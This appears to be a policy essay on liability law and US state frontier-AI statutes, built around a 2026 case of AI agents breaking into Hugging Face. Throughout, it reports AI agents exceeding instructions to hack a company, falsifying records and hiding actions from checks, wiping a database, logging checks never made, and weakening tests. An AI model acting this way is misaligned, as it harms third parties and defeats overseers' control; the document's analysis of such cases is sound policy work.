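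Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The case fits the argument about accidents because it involved one victim, a small loss that had already occurred and an unintentional error. But the tribunal hears small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The chatbot also only gave information, so the case offers little guidance on agents that take actions.

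California has turned the tribunal's main point into a statute. Its AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. As Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* points out, this doesn't make them automatically liable, because they can still raise other defences, including causation, foreseeability and the victim's own fault.

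California's AB 316, which bars companies from claiming in their defense that an AI agent acted on its own, matters more for misalignment than for accidents. A company has much more reason to make that claim when its agent has broken into someone's computer against instructions than when the agent has misread a date.

The AI LEAD Act, a US federal bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would go further. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers, for example over defective design or a failure to warn. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and doesn't seem to have advanced. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

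The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act without waiting for a lawsuit. Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* that an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies on 30 September 2026. Axios reports that the inquiry concerns AI safety and had already been under way for weeks. The FTC doesn't seem to have brought any charges by early October.

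The FTC can act before damage occurs, so this law doesn't deal only with past harm. It can act against a practice that is likely to cause consumers substantial injury, provided consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. It can also act against deceptive claims without proving that anyone lost money. If a company advertised that its agent never acts without permission, while its own tests showed the opposite, the FTC could object to the advertisement before the agent did any damage, whether the agent was misaligned or faulty. These powers would not cover a company that made no promises and had no consumers, such as a laboratory testing a model internally.

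### Why motive rarely matters

The main objection to the claim that liability law mostly addresses accidents is that liability doesn't depend on a machine's motive. An agent that deletes photographs fails to provide the safety that people may expect, whether it misunderstood or was trying to raise its score. A misaligned act can therefore be a defect, and calling the law "mostly about accidents" confuses the kind of harm it compensates with the cause of that harm.

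This objection is largely right about product liability and strict liability. Negligence is more complicated because it depends on what people could foresee and what precautions they took. Reed and colleagues write that this is why legal responsibility for a human agent or a machine is never absolute. They also cite the law professor Andrew Selbst, who argues that many AI errors can't be foreseen unless the system is explainable. So negligence may work badly for honest mistakes as well. Supply chains add to the problem because only the developer knows the model's weaknesses and only the customer knows how it will be used.

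The Hugging Face case shows how hard it can be to prove negligence. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, points out that a victim would have to establish what reasonable care means for a frontier model, although developers themselves can't verify whether a model is aligned. The developer also holds most of the evidence. Weil thinks Hugging Face's best argument is that OpenAI unreasonably switched off safeguards, but he doubts that it would succeed.

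But Weil was writing in July, before it emerged that OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs and continued testing. The staff's decision to continue despite those signs would make a negligence claim considerably easier, whatever the agents were trying to do. By the end of September, OpenAI was facing a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*. Meanwhile, Anthropic was warning that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

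### When motive would matter

*Vicarious liability*, an old doctrine, does depend on why an agent acted. It makes an employer pay for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer was careful. Weil explains that it doesn't apply to AI systems because they aren't legal persons and have no legal duties to break. If legislators gave AI systems such duties, companies could become liable for their agents' conduct as they are for their employees'.

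The difficulty is that employers are generally liable only for what employees do as part of the job. In Weil's analogy, a nightclub is liable for a bouncer who breaks a guest's arm by handling him too roughly, but not for one who leaves the door to attack a romantic rival. An agent that breaks the law to complete its assigned task resembles the first bouncer. An agent that pursues a goal it picked up in training, and that its developers never intended, resembles the second, so the company would probably not be liable for its actions.

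Under this rule, OpenAI would probably be liable for the break-in at Hugging Face, because its agents were pursuing the high score that OpenAI had asked for. But OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the agents that put the group ahead of their own tasks were no longer doing the work OpenAI had assigned them.

Under the rule, a victim's claim would perversely become weaker the more the agent's goals diverged from its developer's. The rule would also bring back the question of what the agent knew and wanted. Product liability avoids both problems.

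*Governing AI Agents*, a forthcoming article by Noam Kolt, applies the law of agency more broadly. Kolt also co-wrote the critique of the EU AI Act by Gardhouse and colleagues. Agency law governs relationships in which one person, the agent, acts for another, the principal. Kolt uses it and the related economic theory mainly to identify what can go wrong: the agent knows more than the principal about what it is doing, it has discretion because no principal can specify every step, and it may not be loyal.

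This vocabulary fits misalignment better than the vocabulary of defects does. The agent that wiped a database to improve its score is rather like a salesman who invents orders to earn a bonus, and lawyers have long had terms for such conduct. Kolt argues, however, that the usual remedies may not work. Principals normally rely on incentives, monitoring and enforcement, but an AI agent has no salary to lose and no assets to seize. It also makes decisions that people can't interpret, too quickly and on too large a scale for ordinary supervision.

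Kolt therefore argues for new technical and legal infrastructure based on three principles. *Inclusivity* means, roughly, that agents should take account of people other than their users. *Visibility* means others can find out which agents are operating and what they are doing. *Liability* means the law holds the people and companies involved responsible for harm. A court can't punish the agent itself, so it still has to decide which person or company should pay.

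### Errors, and harm with no outside victim

The claim that most damage from agents comes from errors is plausible but unproven. No public count of agent damage by cause seems to exist. The MIT AI Risk Repository doesn't provide one, because it counts risks described in documents, not losses. Ordinary users probably encounter errors every day and misaligned agents much less often, which would make errors the most frequent cause. Whether errors also cause the most damage in total is less clear. Only one of the five incidents, the Replit deletion, looks even roughly like an error that harmed a customer, while three of the others involved break-ins at real organisations.

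Even a large number of lawsuits would be a biased source of evidence about agent harms, because people sue only over harms they know about. Moffatt knew what the chatbot had told him and what it had cost him. Someone whose agent hid its mistake, or whose data was secretly copied by another company's agent, may never find out.

Some serious misalignment creates only a risk at first, but courts compensate damage. The recruitment agent that logged checks it never made may have harmed no applicant, in which case nobody could claim compensation. The same is true of a model that learns to behave better when it detects a test.

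Harm inside a developer is even harder for liability law to address. Suppose a company uses a model to help train its successor, and the model quietly weakens the tests that the successor must pass. The only injured party is the developer, which can't sue itself and may not know about the harm. If the successor later injures a customer, that customer can sue, but perhaps years after anyone could have corrected the tests.

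These gaps are real, but they aren't limited to misalignment. An ordinary software bug that weakened the same tests would have no outside victim either.

### When the damage exceeds the company

Liability also influences companies before anything goes wrong, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. This works only up to the amount the company can pay.

Suppose that releasing a model carries a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected loss to society is $1 billion (0.001 × $1 trillion). If the developer has assets of $50 billion, it can't pay more than that, so its expected liability is $50 million (0.001 × $50 billion). The remaining 95% of the expected loss falls on other people.

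Now suppose the developer could halve the risk by spending $100 million on safety. That would reduce the expected harm to society by $500 million, but the developer's expected liability by only $25 million. A company that considered only its legal costs would not spend the money.

The calculation leaves out that the company's owners would also lose its future profits and that its managers presumably don't want to cause a disaster. The gap would be smaller for a richer company. But after human extinction, the company would pay nothing, since no court would remain to order payment.

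Laws that make claims easier to win don't solve this. The Directive forbids any cap on what a manufacturer owes a victim, and it lets member states set up funds to compensate people if the manufacturer is insolvent. The funds may help the victims, but they don't give the manufacturer any more reason to be careful. The size of the harm limits that incentive in the same way whether the trillion dollars of harm would come from a misaligned agent, a terrorist or a coding error in software that runs power stations.

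### Punitive damages for a near miss

The most developed proposal for closing this gap uses tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract, such as negligence. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation wouldn't be feasible. Weil therefore wants courts to charge developers for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens, through *punitive damages*, which a defendant pays on top of compensation. A developer would owe them if its system caused a smaller harm in a way that suggested it could have caused a catastrophe.

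In the example above, the developer's expected liability falls $950 million short of the expected harm. Suppose the same flaw also has a 5% chance of first causing a smaller accident that costs $10 million. If the court added $19 billion in punitive damages after that accident, the developer's expected payment would rise by $950 million (0.05 × $19 billion), which would close the gap. The developer would then have reason to spend the $100 million on safety, provided the spending also made the smaller accident less likely.

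This works only if the smaller accident is reasonably likely to happen first. If its chance were only 1%, the punitive damages would have to be $95 billion, more than the company could pay with its $50 billion in assets. The scheme stops working fully once the chance falls below about 1.9% ($950 million ÷ $50 billion). It would be least effective against an agent that behaved well until it could do enormous damage, which is the form of misalignment that worries many researchers most.

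Weil would combine punitive damages with two other changes, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. One is compulsory liability insurance, with the required cover rising with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. If the developer in the example had to buy $200 billion of cover, up to $250 billion would be available to victims, and the expected liability would rise from $50 million to $250 million. An insurer would also have a reason to inspect the model before release, as a regulator would. But three quarters of the expected harm would still be uncovered, and it isn't clear that any insurer would sell such a policy.

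His other change is strict liability. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI development to keeping a pet tiger, whose owner must pay for a bitten hand even after taking every reasonable precaution. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) makes a similar case based on the OpenAI break-ins. He argues that the risk to computer systems can't be fully removed and that strict liability would spare juries from deciding what responsible AI research looks like.

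This would help a victim like Hugging Face, which would no longer have to prove a lack of reasonable care. But the rule traditionally applies to uncommon activities. Training frontier models may qualify because only a few companies do it, but millions of people may soon use agents at work. Courts might reasonably treat training and use differently.

### Replies to Weil

In comments on the LessWrong post *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, critics of the punitive damages proposal raise the possibility that companies would work hard to eliminate the small accidents that trigger damages while doing little about the catastrophic risk. This resembles specification gaming. For example, a developer could block its agents from deleting more than 50 files at a time. That would prevent many lawsuits without changing the agents' tendencies, and it would also prevent accidents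 that might have alerted others to the risk.

Weil agrees that this is a potential problem. He proposes that punitive damages depend heavily on *elasticity*, meaning how much the catastrophic risk falls when a company reduces the risk of the smaller harm. If preventing deletions does nothing to prevent a catastrophe, a deletion should lead to hardly any punitive damages. This is a good answer in theory, but courts would have to estimate a quantity that researchers can't yet measure, and each side would find experts to support its figure.

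US constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in the example is 1,900 times the compensation. Courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so a careful developer with a dangerous model might not have to pay them. Legislators could change this conduct requirement more easily than the constitutional limit.

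Others would give liability a smaller role. In an article for Lawfare, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that tort law should mostly fill gaps until governments introduce proper regulation of frontier AI. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the basic problem that developers create risks for other people without bearing the cost. Regulators have to know which precautions to demand, whereas liability leaves that to the developer, who usually knows more about its models.

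That is an advantage for harms a company can pay for. For larger harms, the advantage depends on reforms that no legislature seems to have adopted, and on a court estimating the chance of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. If a court can make that estimate after a near miss, a regulator could attempt it before the model's release, when there is still time to require the $100 million precaution.

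## Laws aimed at catastrophic risk and loss of control

A few US states have begun to regulate catastrophic risk before any harm occurs. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first of these laws and has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. These laws are the strongest evidence that regulation addresses more than accidents, because some of their clauses describe a model that deceives its developer or evades the developer's control.

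Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. Critics had objected that it would create new liability for harm from AI and force developers to include a way to shut down their models (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*). SB 53, which California later passed, mostly requires disclosure instead.

### What counts as a catastrophe

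The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
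- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The weapons clause is mainly about misuse, and the evasion clause covers loss of control whatever its cause. The cyberattack clause might not cover a campaign like the 2025 espionage campaign, even if it caused billions of dollars in damage, because people still made a few important decisions in that campaign. The same clause also refers to crimes such as murder and theft, which usually depend on intent, so a court might have to decide what it means for a model to intend something.

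In its findings, the California Legislature attributes catastrophic risks to "malicious uses and malfunctions" and gives loss of control as an example, much as the International AI Safety Report does. New York copied most of that finding but left out the two causes.

A *frontier model* is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk. Most of the duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

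Developers have to report a *critical safety incident*, which can be any of four things:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

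The deception clause is the only one that doesn't require any harm, so it could cover a case that liability law can't, such as a model that quietly weakens the tests its successor must pass. It doesn't cover the recruitment agent that logged checks it had never made, because that agent deceived the software firm rather than the model's developer, and unfair hiring is unlikely to injure 50 people.

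### Duties and penalties

A large developer must publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*. In it, the company explains how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk, how it protects the model's weights and how it uses outside assessors. The framework must also cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

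Before releasing a model, the company publishes a summary of its risk assessments. It also sends the state a confidential summary of any assessments of internal use, normally every three months. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk unless they are reasonable and made in good faith.

The New York State Legislature adopted the same definitions when it amended the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would revise it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

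| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened |
| Report if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Who receives ordinary reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office of the Department of Financial Services |
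| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Mandatory independent audits | None | None |
| New protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |

New York's regulator can add reporting requirements by rule, which may matter more than the shorter deadline. It will also charge large developers for the cost of supervising them, and from 2028 it must publish an annual report with anonymised information about incidents.

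Illinois uses the same definition of a critical safety incident and requires audits from 2028. California and New York both considered requiring audits but dropped them. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 once required independent audits from 2030 and applied its stricter duties from $100 million in revenue. New York's final version also omits third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Another change strengthened the California bill by lowering the threshold from more than 100 deaths in an earlier draft to more than 50 people killed or seriously injured in the final law.

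### Publishing a standard and meeting one

These laws apply to a handful of companies before anyone has suffered harm, and they don't compensate victims. Neither California nor New York lets members of the public sue over a violation, though National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that employees can sue over retaliation for whistleblowing. The RAISE Act leaves people's rights under other laws intact, so a victim in New York can still sue for negligence or a defective product.

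The laws also don't set a level of safety. According to an Assembly analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' plans. The law requires a company to keep the promises in its framework, so a company that promises less has fewer commitments it can be penalized for breaking. For example, a cautious company that commits to pausing any test after a security alert could pay a penalty for continuing, while a competitor with a vaguer framework could lawfully continue the same test.

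The penalties are also small. The developer in the previous section could halve a catastrophic risk by spending $100 million. At $1 million per violation, fines would equal that cost only after 100 violations, and failing to take the precaution isn't a violation unless the developer promised it in its framework. Bad publicity is probably a stronger incentive than the fine.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends light-touch regulation as a way to gather evidence. Governments may entrench bad rules if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait. Under SB 53, companies design their own safety practices and the state may check their claims. This is a reasonable response to uncertainty, provided that the state is able to check. But at a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee,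 said it was unclear whether any company was complying, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor, which California and New York dropped. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding. However, if a company wrote the auditor commitment into its published framework, SB 53 would require the company to follow it.

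Congress could still override the states. Jacobs, in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*, reports that Senator Ted Cruz pledged to revive his effort to stop states from regulating AI because he considers a patchwork of standards "cataclysmic". In October 2026 the California Department of Justice, in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, counted three federal attempts to prevent state regulation. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opposed all three. None seems to have displaced the state laws by mid-November. In preparation for a federal system, New York lets its regulator accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule instead of its own.

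### Whether the Hugging Face break-in was reportable

The July 2026 break-in was the first serious test of these definitions, and it seems like the kind of event legislators had in mind.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, analyzed SB 53 clause by clause. The three clauses that require harm don't apply, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. Only the deception clause could apply, and every part of it is open to argument. The table combines their analysis with later findings from METR and OpenAI.

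| Requirement | Reasons to think the break-in met it | Reasons to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, and some falsified records of their actions | They may simply have used every available means to pass, and METR found falsified records only in small tests |
| This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour | The test was meant to measure hacking of an assigned target, not deception | OpenAI had switched off safeguards precisely to see what the models could do |
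| It demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk | Hundreds of agents attacked a real company without human direction | The harm was small, and most improvements in capability raise the risk to some extent |

The argument about deception has become stronger since July, when Arnold and Llerena observed that public reports didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide anything. In August, METR reported that the agents had tried to hide things, at least from automated checks.

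The exception for evaluations is also narrower than some summaries suggest. Mission Local describes SB 53 as covering incidents "outside of an evaluation", but the statute excludes only evaluations designed to elicit this particular behaviour. KQED observes that the models were told to hack but "were not told to leave the building", so on the most natural reading, the exception doesn't protect OpenAI.

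Catastrophic risk is the hardest requirement. The statute doesn't specify what the increase in risk should be measured against. A coordinated attack on an outside company surely suggests a higher risk than OpenAI expected of its models before the test. But if the incident itself has to show a plausible route to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, stealing benchmark-related material probably isn't enough.

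California's officials took the narrower view. At the hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, also concludes that the attack probably falls below the thresholds in all three states.

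Snow's statement carries weight because his office receives the reports. But he made it two weeks before METR and OpenAI published their findings, and no court has ruled on the question. The break-in was probably not reportable, though the case for reporting it is stronger than it looked in August.

Arnold and Llerena see a more general flaw, which is that the report is meant to start an investigation, but a company often can't tell whether an incident involved deception or increased the risk until someone has investigated it. New York's law would have the same problem because its definition is identical.

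Even a mandatory report would have added little in this case. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July and announced this the next day. California's reporting deadline would have been 4 August, and New York's would have been 23 July if its law had been in force. A report only has to give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. OpenAI's public account already covered most of that.

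### The lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the break-in and other incidents, relying on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The press accounts mention no claim under SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law is a general statute against unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*). So the state's main response to one of the clearest cases of agents exceeding their instructions was to use an older law that has no threshold for deaths or computing power.

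Bonta rejects the idea of "rogue AI systems run amok" and calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company takes misalignment seriously and that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge. The state is describing a management failure, while the company is describing a technical problem. Commentators had already proposed two similar readings of the incident. The court may not have to choose between them, because the state's case concerns OpenAI's safeguards and its public statements.

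The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that only 27 of these incidents were public when the state filed the suit, and cautions that the larger figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks. The allegations are untested. If they are accurate, more than 50 incidents were still undisclosed to the public, and California learned of them through an investigation of OpenAI that included a subpoena.

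The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, much less than SB 53 allows. The more important remedy is an injunction, which could force OpenAI to change how it tests its models, whereas SB 53 lets developers choose how they test.

### Which grades of loss of control the laws reach

"Loss of control" can mean anything from a brief lapse to human extinction, and SB 53 uses the phrase without defining it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, propose three grades of loss of control. They rate each scenario on *severity* (how many people it affects and how badly) and *persistence* (how hard it is to stop the harm).

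| Grade | Meaning | Reach of SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, relatively easy to contain | Reportable if it causes bodily injury, or if it meets the deception clause |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain | Developers must plan for it if it could pass 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Strict loss of control | Maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction | Developers must plan for it, but no authority would remain to enforce anything afterwards |

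Stix and colleagues plotted 12 scenarios from the literature using economic damage as a stand-in for both axes, and they warn that the boundaries aren't exact. The laws are strongest on bounded and strict loss of control, which are the main concern of the duty to assess catastrophic risk. Neither has clearly happened yet. Most incidents so far have been deviations, which developers rarely have to report. The break-in at Hugging Face was probably a deviation too, since the company detected and stopped it and reported that the agents had accessed only five customer datasets.

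The injury requirement leads to odd results. An incident is reportable if a developer loses control of a model and one person breaks an arm, but it may not be if hundreds of agents break into a company and nobody is hurt.

A federal bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has a much lower threshold. Stix and colleagues quote its definition, which includes any system that behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond the scope its operators intended. This would clearly cover the Hugging Face break-in, but also Replit's coding agent ignoring a code freeze. A definition that broad might suit research, and the bill would mainly have the Department of Energy evaluate such risks. But it would produce far too many reports if it were used to trigger urgent reporting.

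Stix and colleagues also argue that loss of control could start with a "pure malfunction" rather than misalignment, and they expect such malfunctions to occur occasionally even if researchers solved alignment. SB 53 is consistent with this, because its loss-of-control clause doesn't specify why control must have failed. A coding error that disabled a developer's shutdown system and led to an injury would count. The laws aimed at catastrophe therefore cover some accidents, just as product liability covers some misaligned behaviour.

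The practical protections in Apollo Research's report focus on where people deploy a system, what resources it can reach and what permissions it has. State law barely regulates these choices when someone other than the developer makes them. A power company that gave an agent control of its grid would have no duties under SB 53 unless it had also trained a frontier model.

### Too speculative or too late

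In a 2024 letter to Newsom, eight members of Congress from California called the concerns behind SB 1047 "hypothetical". Two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local after the break-in that they didn't regret opposing the bill. Khanna wants federal regulation instead, so his objection is no longer mainly that the risk is speculative. The law professor Klonick (2026) is more sceptical of the alarm, and argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype about AI going rogue steers regulators towards the wrong fixes.

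This view is harder to defend for cyberattacks than it was in 2024, since models have broken into real organisations without anyone asking them to. It is still partly right about catastrophes, because no agent has come close to injuring 50 people, and the link between the Hugging Face attack and an event on that scale is still a forecast. But the objection is weaker against SB 53 than against a law that restricted development, because a company with $500 million in revenue can easily afford to publish a framework.

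Arnold and Llerena think the reporting thresholds are too high to provide early warning. They argue that if companies have to report only after deaths or enormous damage, the government will already know about the incident. They would base reporting on how much people can learn about risk from an incident, so that unexpected behaviour, advanced cyber or biological capabilities and failed safeguards would qualify even if no one was injured. Companies could send a short notice first and the details later to limit the burden of reporting.

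People who consider catastrophic risk speculative have good reason to support the reporting of smaller incidents, because those reports could settle whether the risk is real. The Carnegie report defends SB 53 as a source of such evidence, but the law's incident reports will provide little of it under the current thresholds.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. OpenAI, whose leaders opposed SB 1047, now wants a stronger SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's proposal that developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information.

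That would cover the attack on Hugging Face and at least some of Anthropic's breaches. It would probably not cover the warning signs from May to early July, because they involved OpenAI's own systems rather than a third party's. OpenAI also asked for stronger protection against models that circumvent a developer's internal security. If legislators had also required reports of those failures, the state could have learned about the agents before they reached Hugging Face.
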